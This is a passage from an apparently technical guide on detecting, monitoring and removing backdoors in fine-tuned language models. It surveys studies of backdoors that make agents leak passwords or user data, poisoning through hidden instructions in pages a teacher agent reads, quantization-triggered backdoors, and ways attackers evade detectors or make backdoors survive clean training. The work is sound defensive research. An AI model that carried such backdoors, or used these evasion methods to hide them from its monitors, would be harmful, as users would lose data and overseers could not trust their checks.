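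For every token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activation a and each direction,

$$c_i(a) = \frac{a \cdot u_i}{\lVert a \rVert}.$$

It first processes tens of thousands of ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest value for each direction. It then flags any input containing a token whose value falls outside one of these ranges. For example, if the recorded values for one direction ranged from −0.08 to 0.11, it would flag an input containing a token with a value of 0.34.

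#### How many false alarms to expect

Simple probability gives an upper limit on the false positive rate. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations and receives one more of the same kind. For any one direction, the new conversation has a 1/n chance of having the highest value so far and a 1/n chance of having the lowest. With t directions,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}.$$

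With 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the limit is 4%. The measured rates were lower, probably in part because a conversation that is unusual in one direction is often unusual in several others. They averaged between 0.2% and 0.7% on conversations like those used for calibration and were below 0.4% on questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. On a third set, from another source, the rate reached 1.3% for one model. A team should therefore calibrate the monitor on its own users' requests where it can.

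#### Detection rates

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, all with backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. In the current version of the paper, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations in eight of the nine, once the model had written its answer. It flagged 67% in the ninth, a LoRA adapter that responds to any of three triggers, although the paper's summary gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine.

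Two of that adapter's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations, so the calibration data had probably widened the normal range to include them. But common words can't be the whole explanation, because when the team trained a similar adapter with three rare words as triggers, the monitor still flagged only 70% of the triggered conversations.

Detection also depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor. In an earlier version of the study, the fully fine-tuned models were trained on a small dataset of uneven quality and often gave incoherent answers. The monitor caught only 56% and 73% of triggered conversations for two of their three trigger types. After the team improved the data and retrained the models, these rates rose to 100% and 93%.

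The directions from the weights improve detection over a plain comparison of activations. On five Llama 2 models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, the monitor flagged 99% to 100% of triggered prompts. A simpler detector, which measured only the distance between the suspect model's activations and the base model's, flagged 12% to 97% at a false positive rate of 2%. BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's outputs, flagged at most 32% at the same rate.

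The team also tested three models trained to "forget" certain knowledge, such as the Harry Potter books or dangerous biology. The monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about the forgotten subject. None of these models had a backdoor, but the results suggest that a backdoor triggered by a broad topic could be harder to detect than one triggered by a secret phrase.

#### What the monitor can do before deployment

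These detection rates are for triggered conversations, so they don't measure how likely the method is to identify a backdoored model before anyone uses the trigger. If the calibration conversations contain no trigger, a backdoored model can pass through the whole process undetected. If they contain one, the monitor may learn to treat the trigger as normal.

A reviewer can still learn what a fine-tune emphasised by reading the conversations with the most extreme values. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations and three widely used models, and had a language model summarise what the extreme examples for each direction had in common. The summaries for Qwen 2.5 mentioned emoji much more often than those for the other two. When the team gave the models 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The team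 notes that this method can't find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the conversations.

After deployment, the monitor is more useful if someone reviews its alarms promptly. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a service with 10,000 harmless requests a day would get about 50 false alarms. In its monitoring mode, the method widens the normal range each time it flags an input, so the same trigger might not raise an alarm again. It would be safer to keep the old range until someone has checked the flagged input.

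The method also depends on having the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the suspect model's weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An attacker can rearrange a model's internal units so that it works exactly as before but the difference between its weights and the base model's becomes meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that this would make the difference unusually large, which a reviewer could notice before setting up the monitor.

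### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Each of these methods has its own test models and measure of success, so the published figures don't show which one a reviewer should choose. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several of them on one scale. They converted the differences in weights, activations and outputs into ranked lists of words, then checked how high a word related to the payload ranked in each list. The combined lists contain 72,558 words. First place is best, and a rank in the thousands is of little use.

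They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them twice, as a LoRA adapter and as a full fine-tune. Each of the six resulting models also had a suppressed version, which made 12 settings. The suppressed versions were trained to give the payload's words very little probability when the trigger was absent. For the backdoor that answers harmful requests, this training penalized words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure".

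The weight reading with the refined J-lens did best, with a related word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was a backdoor that made the model speak badly of Elon Musk, where the highest-ranked related word was 20th. ADL used the ordinary logit lens, and its combined list from all layers had no related word in the top 60 in any setting. It did better in single layers, but a reviewer wouldn't know which layer to trust.

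#### Two results that were not detections

The team's control models, which saw the same prompts with normal answers, showed that two apparent successes said nothing specific about a backdoor.

One of the 11 successes involved the LoRA adapter that answers harmful requests when the trigger is present. No single word describes that payload, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words the model had stopped using, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The best weight reading ranked a refusal word first, but a refusal word also ranked second in the control, which had learned to refuse the same requests. The method had detected that training changed how the model refuses, which a harmless safety fine-tune could also do, so they discount this success. The suppressed version of the same adapter arguably should be discounted too, since its best refusal word ranked third. That would leave nine successes.

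The other false success was the weight scan for triggers, which did about as well on the controls. A reviewer who compared a suspect model only with its base model would have taken both results as evidence of a backdoor.

The controls do not cover every kind of false alarm. If a company fine-tuned a model for a marine museum, "whale" would probably rank high for an innocent reason. The team did not test this case, and it describes its ranks as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

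#### Two kinds of evasion

The team tested several ways of hiding a backdoor that brings up whales after a secret string. The table gives the rank of the best whale-related word, with the refined J-lens for both the weight and activation readings:

| Version of the backdoor | Weight difference | Activation difference (ADL) | Output difference (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 1 |
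| Suppressed on ordinary text | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units rearranged | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Change kept out of the weights that the method reads | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Activation and output comparisons fail in the same cases because both rely on the backdoor leaving a trace when the model processes ordinary text. Reading the weights depends instead on where and how the model stores the change. No method resisted both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using at least one from each group, but they did not test a backdoor that combined the two evasions.

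They also used far more poisoned data than a careful attacker might, with triggered examples making up 20% to 50% of the training data in every model. If the share were 1%, the strongest directions in the weight difference would probably reflect the legitimate part of the fine-tune, and the payload's words could rank much lower on the list.

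## What fine-tuning does to an inherited backdoor, and what to check while it runs

Clean fine-tuning often weakens an inherited backdoor, but a team can't rely on it to remove one. In published tests, attack success rates after clean training range from 0% to 100%, and attackers can build backdoors that survive it. Fine-tuning can also add a new backdoor, or activate behaviour that was absent when the team first reviewed the model.

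### How much survives clean training

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). A backdoor that made models write insecure code survived safety training, including reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, but newer measurements of backdoor survival vary much more.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, backdoored three coding agents so that a certain code comment made them send a file of passwords to an attacker. They then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer would, first with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of agents at work, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software problems.

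| Parameters | Attack success before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning. More training on the same data could weaken the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor further but did not eliminate it. When the comment appeared early in the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from only 100 tests, so the rise may be due to chance. That model would probably have failed an ordinary review anyway, because it solved only 20 of 300 benchmark tasks after the team planted the backdoor, down from 101 before.

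*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning weakened the backdoor far less. The agents in this study leaked user data when they met a trigger. After fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% on a customer-service benchmark. On a web-browsing benchmark it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data was the original training set without the poisoned examples. The two teams used different triggers, tasks and training settings, so it is unclear why their results differ so much.

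Reinforcement learning also barely weakened the backdoor in Boisvert's tests. Three passes over 200 clean tasks raised one agent's task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, which an agent can do while leaking a customer's data.

A backdoor from pretraining can be hard to see until the model is fine-tuned, so a team that tests only the raw base model could miss one that its own instruction tuning will bring out. Hu and colleagues also tested their 4-billion-parameter model between the stages of clean training. Before supervised fine-tuning, the backdoors triggered by a file path and by a rare string seldom worked, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format. After supervised fine-tuning, the file path produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts for 91%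 to 93% of prompts, and the share stayed in that range through preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the share fell only slightly over the same stages, from 13.1% to 10.5%.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning can also depend on the new task. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied BERT, an older type of model that teams fine-tune to classify text. The attacker ties a trigger to a fixed internal vector during pretraining, so that the trigger pushes any classifier built on the model towards one label. After clean fine-tuning, one such attack worked 88% of the time on a classifier for offensive language but only 11% of the time on one for film reviews, where the rate for a clean model was 9%. Two other attacks worked at least 99% of the time on both classifiers.

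Measuring a model's ordinary accuracy does little to show whether a backdoor has survived fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that reveals its operator's hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on news classification, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, yet the model's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model.

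### Why clean data may not erase the rule

Fine-tuning lowers a loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the training answers. Each step moves the weights θ a small distance against the gradient of the loss on clean data, G_clean. Now let L_bd be the loss on triggered prompts paired with the payload, so that a low value means a strong backdoor, and let G_bd be its gradient. Zhan and colleagues approximate the effect of one clean step of size η as

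$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, G_bd is (3, 4) and η is 0.01. If the clean gradient is (4, −3), its dot product with G_bd is zero and the backdoor doesn't change. If the clean gradient is (−2, 0), the dot product is −6, so the backdoor's loss rises by 0.06 and the backdoor gets weaker. If the clean gradient is (2, 0), clean training makes the backdoor stronger.

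Clean examples never activate the backdoor, so making it stronger or weaker barely affects their loss. Their gradient is therefore small for weights that matter only when the trigger is present. But a backdoor shares most of its weights with the model's other abilities, so training can disturb it as a side effect. In all three of Zhan's models, the clean gradient pointed in a direction that would slightly weaken the backdoor, which is consistent with the drop in the table.

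The backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model for which the dot product was close to zero. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. The attack success rate before fine-tuning poorly predicts how well a backdoor will survive. Souly and colleagues planted several backdoors that all worked nearly every time at first but faded at different speeds during further clean pretraining.

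An attacker can use the same analysis to make a backdoor survive fine-tuning. Zhan's 7-billion-parameter model, given extra training before release, kept an attack success rate of 74% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% for the plain version. The attacker in this test knew what kind of work the developer's agent would do but had not seen the developer's data.

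In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The success rates of plain backdoors fell to 70%, 0% and 4% after fine-tuning on clean examples of the task they targeted. Backdoors designed to last still worked at least 99% of the time, even after a second round of fine-tuning on code and mathematics.

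Mixing in clean examples of the original task, a common remedy for forgetting, made these lasting backdoors more effective. When Cui and colleagues left that task out of the second round, one model's attack success rate fell to 67% and its accuracy on the task fell to 81%. Including the clean examples raised attack success to 100% and accuracy to 88%.

Fine-tuning can't change a backdoor that is outside the weights. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a small piece of logic to the model's structure that counts how often the trigger appears and does nothing until the count reaches a threshold. Once it did, the attack worked about 99% of the time in text classifiers. If the threshold were in the thousands, even a tester who knew the trigger would probably stop before reaching it. Reviewing the files and code is a better defence, especially if the team loads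 the weights into its own trusted copy of the architecture.

### What fine-tuning can add

#### Poisoned examples in the team's data

A team can start from a clean model and still produce a backdoored one if some of the fine-tuning data is poisoned. In Boisvert's customer-service tests, which used about 4,000 training examples, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. Because the success rate rises so sharply between 80 and 100, a filter that removes most of the poisoned examples could prevent the backdoor.

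The filters they tested were not nearly that good. Four guardrail models, which developers use to screen text for harmful content, caught between 0% and 7.8% of directly poisoned examples. The model that caught the most poisoned examples in the customer-service data also flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones, because these contain addresses and card numbers.

The attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the dataset. Many developers let a strong "teacher" agent browse websites or use tools, then train a smaller model on the records. Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden instructions in pages and tool outputs that the teacher would read. Some of the teacher's records then included a data leak, and the smaller model learned to leak data too. Training raised the rate at which it followed the hidden instructions from 17% to 100% in the customer-service tests and from 41% to 92% in the web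 tests. One guardrail caught 69.3% of the poisoned web records with no false positives, but it missed more than 370 of the 1,242. In another test, 225 poisoned records had been enough for a backdoor to begin working.

Testing a suspicious batch of data by itself can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 5,000 of the resulting lists, which contained only numbers, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

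Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the first 5,000 lists, so training can link German to either one, and it favours the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. The added lists show the same task without German, which makes the name the better predictor of German.

The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. Training on outdated bird names, again with Michael as the trigger, made the same type of model adopt a 19th-century persona in 8% of triggered answers. That rose to 72% when the team added current bird names. A reviewer should therefore test any new data source together with the rest of the training set.

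#### Behaviour that appears after fine-tuning

Some models behave normally until a user fine-tunes them. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes models that began to insert the word "McDonald" in up to about half of their answers after fine-tuning on ordinary datasets. The behaviour lasted through 10,000 training steps. It was weaker on one instruction dataset whose examples worked directly against it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such attacks lose much of their strength when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour.

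Fine-tuning can activate an attack by accident. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a Llama model with dormant behaviour that its makers had not designed to respond to fine-tuning. Within 100 steps of training on Wikipedia text, two versions of the attack reached success rates of 71% and 93%. On a dataset of coding instructions, one version stayed at zero, and the other peaked at 14% before falling to zero.

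Testing the original model's outputs can't reveal behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning. But the McDonald payload appeared without a secret trigger, so ordinary prompts can expose it after fine-tuning if they cover more than the new task.

#### Behaviour that appears after quantization

Quantization rounds weights, so different full-precision models can become the same quantized model. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.1, for instance, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can use this to publish a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after rounding.

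Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that this works with GGUF formats. They tested three models and nine types of quantization, and report an increase of 88.7 percentage points in insecure code. As *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out, a team that evaluates the model only at its original precision never creates the condition that activates the backdoor.

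An adapter can have the same effect on a trusted base model. The attack in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) needs only a malicious LoRA adapter, which becomes active when the user quantizes the base. The attacker doesn't have to know which quantization settings the user will choose.

#### Base models that leak the training data

A malicious base model can also put the team's own data at risk. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes base models trained to repeat their training queries when given a secret instruction. When a team fine-tunes such a model on private data, this behavior extends to the new queries, and the attacker can extract them through normal access to the finished model. Developers often name their base model publicly, which helps the attacker find models to target.

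Models can leak training data without any attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning made training data easier to extract by every measure in the study. A team should therefore remove passwords, names and customer records before training, even if it trusts the base model. It can also add a few invented records and later check whether the model repeats them, although a model that leaks only after a secret instruction may pass this test.

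### What to check while training runs

Before training, the team records where each example came from, including which model wrote it and which websites or tools an agent used to produce it. The team then searches the whole dataset for unusual strings that recur with the same answer, and for web addresses or commands that the task doesn't need. *GradSentry* (2026) proposes a filter that looks for poisoned examples using the spectral entropy of their gradients.

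The team also keeps an untouched copy of the suspect model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. If a strange behaviour appears between two checkpoints, a log of the training order narrows the search to the examples the model saw in between.

These files support two comparisons. Subtracting the suspect's weights from a checkpoint's shows what the team's own data added, but an inherited backdoor is in both models and mostly cancels out. To look for an inherited backdoor, the team has to subtract a trusted base model's weights from the suspect's.

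If the budget allows, the team also trains a trusted model of the same type on the same data with the same settings. Behaviour that appears only in the suspect model deserves investigation, since behaviour that appears in both probably comes from the data. This second run may take only a few hours for a small adapter, but it roughly doubles the computing bill for a large full fine-tune.

The evidence behind the possible warning signs is uneven:

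| What the team watches | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Success on the intended task | Tested and uninformative. The poisoned agents of Boisvert and colleagues matched clean ones |
| Size and concentration of weight changes | Tested on finished adapters. Accuracy often fell on unfamiliar attacks and other base models |
| Token probabilities on fixed prompts | Tested on finished updates. Bulut's output comparison caught most backdoored ones, but an attacker can suppress the signal |
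| Changes in answers to fixed prompts | Good practice, and a direct way to look for behaviour like the McDonald payload |
| Loss on small groups of examples | Good practice |

The team should break the loss down by group, such as by data source, because the average can hide a backdoor. Suppose 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and their loss falls from 3.0 to 0.1. The average loss falls by only about 0.007, but the breakdown may show that one small group has become almost perfectly predictable. Standard disclaimers and fixed formats cause the same pattern, so someone has to read the examples.

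The prompt set should cover subjects outside the new task and stay the same throughout training. At each checkpoint, the team compares the answers with those of the suspect model before fine-tuning and those of the matched clean run. If an earlier check recovered a possible trigger, the team also tests it at every checkpoint, since attack success can rise again after falling. In one of Cui's models, a backdoor's attack success rate fell to 4% after the first round of clean training and rose to 17% after the second.

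These tests need many repetitions. One of Zhan's agents still produced the payload on 2 of 100 triggered inputs at the end of training. At that rate, a team that ran 50 tests would have a 36% chance of never seeing the payload, while an attacker could keep trying.

### Screening the version that will ship

After training, the team merges any adapters, quantizes the model and repeats the screening on the exact files it will deploy. It runs the fixed prompts on both the full-precision and quantized versions. Small differences are normal, but a new kind of answer in the quantized version is a reason to stop. Passing in one quantization format does not show that the others are safe, so a team that later switches to a smaller format has to test again.

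Detectors also need recalibrating, because thresholds set on the original model may not suit the fine-tuned one. Boisvert and colleagues tried Zhong and Raghunathan's activation monitor on their fine-tuned agents. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. They had calibrated the customer-service agent's monitor on the fine-tuning data, which was mostly general tool use, with few examples of the airline tasks in the test.

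### Trying to remove a backdoor

Removing a backdoor works best when the team knows the trigger. Zhao and colleagues search for triggers in BERT-type models, add the ones they find to ordinary training examples, and fine-tune the model to give the correct answer despite the triggers. On a sentiment task, three attacks had success rates between 76% and 100% after ordinary fine-tuning. This training reduced the rates to between 8% and 10%, about the same as the 8% for a clean model. The method relies on how these particular backdoors store their triggers, so it is less certain to work on a chat model or an agent.

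Other methods work without knowledge of the trigger. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes one that replaces a random half of the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model, then fine-tunes the result on clean data. A team that has a suitable clean model could often start from that model instead of the suspect one. Consistency training methods such as CROW fine-tune a model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that triggers cause abrupt changes.

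*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* describes a method that blocks a few internal features shared by several kinds of backdoor. On Qwen3-8B, poisoned training normally produced a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests 95% of the time. Blocking the features during that training cut this to 3%. For a backdoor that makes the model give a fixed reply, the rate fell from 100% to 0%. Backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were harder to prevent, and on a smaller Gemma model, the rate for one harmful-advice backdoor barely changed, from 32% to 29%.

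These figures measure how well the method prevents a backdoor from forming while a model trains on poisoned data. They don't show that it can remove one the model already has. A related experiment suppressed single features in models that already had backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced attack success by 98% for harmful answers, 44% for refusals and only 8% for the fixed reply. The paper treats this as a way to study backdoors, not as a defence ready for use.

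A team that flags a model is usually better off discarding it. Without the trigger, the team can't measure whether removal worked, and a model that stops responding to one trigger may still respond to another. Clarke and colleagues put five backdoors in a single model, each with its own name and language. Khilar found that even restoring the weights that reveal a trigger can leave the backdoor working. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, found that complete removal is an unsolved problem.

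Starting again from a trusted base model often takes less work than proving that a repair worked. The team can screen its dataset again and fine-tune the trusted model on it. It can also keep an isolated copy of the rejected model for testing backdoor detectors.

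## How far published detection rates can be trusted

Researchers who publish a backdoor detector usually also make the backdoored models they test it on, and those models tend to resemble the ones they used to develop the detector. The detector may do much worse on a model for which someone else chose the trigger, payload and training settings.

### Hidden test models

TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA started in 2020, tested backdoor detectors on models the detectors' developers had never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report. In each round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored models, gave the competing teams some of them to practise on, and ran the detectors the teams submitted on models they had kept hidden. The first rounds used image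 classifiers. Later rounds used text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and then, in April 2024, large language models.

Most detectors relied on either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis worked very well in some rounds and poorly in others. On object detectors, one linear classifier had an AUC of 0.96 in one round but only 0.52 in a later one, little better than guessing. The earlier round used two model architectures and a single dataset, while the later one had more variety in both. The best detector in the later round used trigger inversion and reached 0.93.

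Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, even when the dataset and the type of trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes, whereas a small model needs bigger changes that stand out. They also caution that a larger model gives the detector more features to learn from, so too few training examples may explain part of the decline. Lelle's weight statistic showed the same decline between two sizes of Qwen.

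Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds, but results depended heavily on who built the detector. In one round with sentiment classifiers, a Purdue University team reached an AUC of 0.94 with trigger inversion and an Indiana University team reached 0.79.

#### The language-model round

Two teams scored an AUC of 1.00 in the language-model round. One used BAIT, a method by Shen and colleagues that searches for the payload. After the organisers revised the round, BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without tuning.

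This is strong evidence that BAIT works on the kind of backdoor in that round. The models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the triggers and payloads were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. These payloads suit BAIT, which searches for fixed wording. The round provides little evidence about payloads such as insecure code or slanted opinions, and the programme did not test models with more than about 7 billion parameters. These limits explain why the same report can describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, citing triggers such as abstract concepts or the course of a conversation, as well as the huge number of possible inputs.

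A detector can also have a perfect AUC without giving confident probabilities. TrojAI asked for the probability that each model had a backdoor and measured the error with cross-entropy, which is 0.69 for a detector that always answers 50%. The two detectors with perfect AUCs scored 0.32 and 0.28, the same as if they had given the correct answer a probability of 73% and 76%, respectively, every time.

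Flagging a model is also much easier than recovering its trigger. According to Khilar, gradient-based methods in the 2023 language-model edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, recovered about a sixth of the triggers in Pythia models (a recall of about 0.16). A baseline that sampled sentences at random had comparable recall.

#### Detectors that learned the test

TrojAI's organisers tested whether detectors had learned to recognise backdoors in general or only those of one round by running the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. A detector from the research institute SRI did well on its own round, the fourth, but poorly on the second and third, although all three rounds had the same task. Some of the Purdue team's detectors generalised better with each round, so improvement is possible.

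Overfitting also appeared within a round. Three successive entries from the Purdue team did very well on the practice models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next entry did better on the hidden models despite doing worse on the practice models. A published result based only on the practice models might therefore have favoured the wrong version. The organisers also kept a second hidden set to check whether teams were learning the first through repeated submissions. Results on the two sets were similar in the entries they examined, so the teams probably were not.

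A further analysis found that many detectors were robust to changes in architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The finding about architecture and source data fits poorly with the two object-detection rounds. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, although the gains varied on the holdout models.

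#### Triggers nobody planted

Clean models often contain weaknesses that look like backdoors. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Such natural triggers caused many of the programme's false positives.

Triggers that a search finds in clean models can be hard to tell from real ones. In object detectors, a search can find a small patch that changes a clean model's answers more than half the time. The patches that the Purdue team's search recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because those backdoors responded only to the exact trigger. Success rate alone could not separate clean models from backdoored ones, so the team also measured how confident the model was in each wrong answer. For image classifiers, the team built a filter that discards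 a recovered trigger if its features match the natural differences between two classes. The filter improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by between 2% and 41%.

The later rounds also tested ways of removing backdoors. On image classifiers, one method reduced the attack success rate to 7% with little loss of accuracy. Simple pruning, which deletes selected weights, left the rate at 24% and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. Even at 7%, an attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal.

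### Backdoors trained more or less intensively

Training settings matter because an attacker can choose them freely. Benchmarks usually include backdoored models trained with typical settings, which let researchers create an effective backdoor quickly. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker trains a backdoor either more gently or much more intensively than usual.

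The study used three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS, both from the Purdue team, search for a trigger. The third is a classifier that learns from weight statistics, based on the winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. All three worked reasonably well on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models with a false positive rate of 4%, DBS detected 69% with a rate of 17%, and the weight-based classifier detected 69% with a rate of 0%.

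The main experiment combined two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors, which gives 18 settings. Gentler training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of them, and so did more intensive training. Further tests on other models included some very large drops:

| Model | Detector | Detected, usual training | Detected, gentler training | Detected, more intensive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
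| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Weight statistics | 77% | 17% | 7% |
| Electra-Base | PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base | DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| RoBERTa-Large | PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large | DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Weight statistics | 100% | 89% | 0% |

The attacker lost almost nothing by doing this, since every model in the table had an attack success rate above 90% and ordinary accuracy stayed about the same regardless of how the model was trained.

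Yan and colleagues looked into why the detectors failed. A trigger search flags a model if it finds a trigger with a low enough loss. In one example, the loss at the real trigger was about 0.6 after the usual training but about 5.0 after gentler training, so even a search that found the real trigger would probably not have recognised it. After intensive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, so the gradient gives the search no direction to follow. Intensive training also moves the weights so far that they no longer resemble any of the examples the weight classifier learned from.

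A developer could add backdoored models trained at different intensities to the calibration set, which Yan and colleagues suggest but did not test. Their evidence comes mostly from older, small text classifiers, and the Llama result covers a single detector, dataset and type of trigger. The evidence shows that a detection rate measured at one training intensity may be a poor guide to the rate at another, though not that BAIT or Microsoft's scanner would fail in the same way. Most published rates for language models cover a narrow range of settings.

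### What a small test can support

Even if the test models were typical of what a reviewer will meet, there are often too few of them to support the claims people make. Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is p. The chance that it flags none of n clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with zero false positives, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

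$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%. The rate may well be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show that. To claim a rate below 1%, a developer has to test about 300 clean models without a false positive. One false positive among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

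Small samples also weaken comparisons between methods. Khilar found that a difference in training settings between the suspect model and the clean references could cause false positives, and corrected for it by rescaling each model's weight change to a typical size. This reduced the number of clean models flagged from 2 of 6 to 0 of 6. The correction makes sense, but such a small improvement could easily arise by chance.

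Perfect detection rates need the same caution. Khilar's method found a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors. A method that succeeds only 81% of the time would still find one in all 14 in one such test out of twenty.

These limits account only for chance. They assume that the test models are independent examples of the models a reviewer will meet, which is often untrue. If a team trains 50 clean models on the same dataset with different random seeds, it learns about that dataset but little about the variety of models on a public hub. A larger test of the same kind would narrow the range but not make it more relevant to those models.

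### Clean models that saw the trigger's words

A useful set of clean models includes some that were trained on text containing the trigger's words but learned to answer normally. Without them, a detector that only picks up unusual words in the training data will appear to detect backdoors.

Suppose a researcher trains backdoored models on prompts that sometimes begin with "Zenith protocol:" and clean models on prompts that never do. The backdoored models then differ from the clean ones both in having seen the phrase and in having learned to misbehave after it. If a detector separates the two groups perfectly, the researcher can't tell which difference it picked up.

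One of Khilar's comparisons shows how much of a signal can come from the words alone. It ranked all 49,152 tokens by how strongly each model's weight changes acted on them, without the later correction for normal variation. The table gives the rank of " protocol", one of the trigger's tokens:

| Model compared with the base model | Rank of " protocol" |
|---|---|
| Three backdoored models | 1, 3 and 5 |
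| Clean model that saw the phrase and answered honestly | 107 |
| Clean model trained on unrelated data | 18,686 |

Exposure to the phrase alone moved the word from the middle of the list to near the top. The backdoor moved it further, so the ranking contains some information about the backdoor, but the comparison with unrelated data greatly exaggerates how much. In an early version of the experiment, where the trigger was the most common opening phrase in the training data, one of its tokens ranked as high as fourth in comparisons between two models without backdoors.

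The honest model in the table is what Khilar calls a twin. It shows what effect the trigger words have without the payload. Khilar's training data also includes harmless phrases, which test whether the method can tell the trigger from a similar phrase in the same model. Petrowitsch and colleagues needed controls like the twin to discover that two of their apparent successes were not specific to backdoors.

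Such controls roughly double the work of building a test set. They also tend to make the results look worse, which may be one reason they are rare.

### Proofs that some backdoors can't be found

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions, so better tests and detectors can't solve the whole problem. The best-known proofs are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

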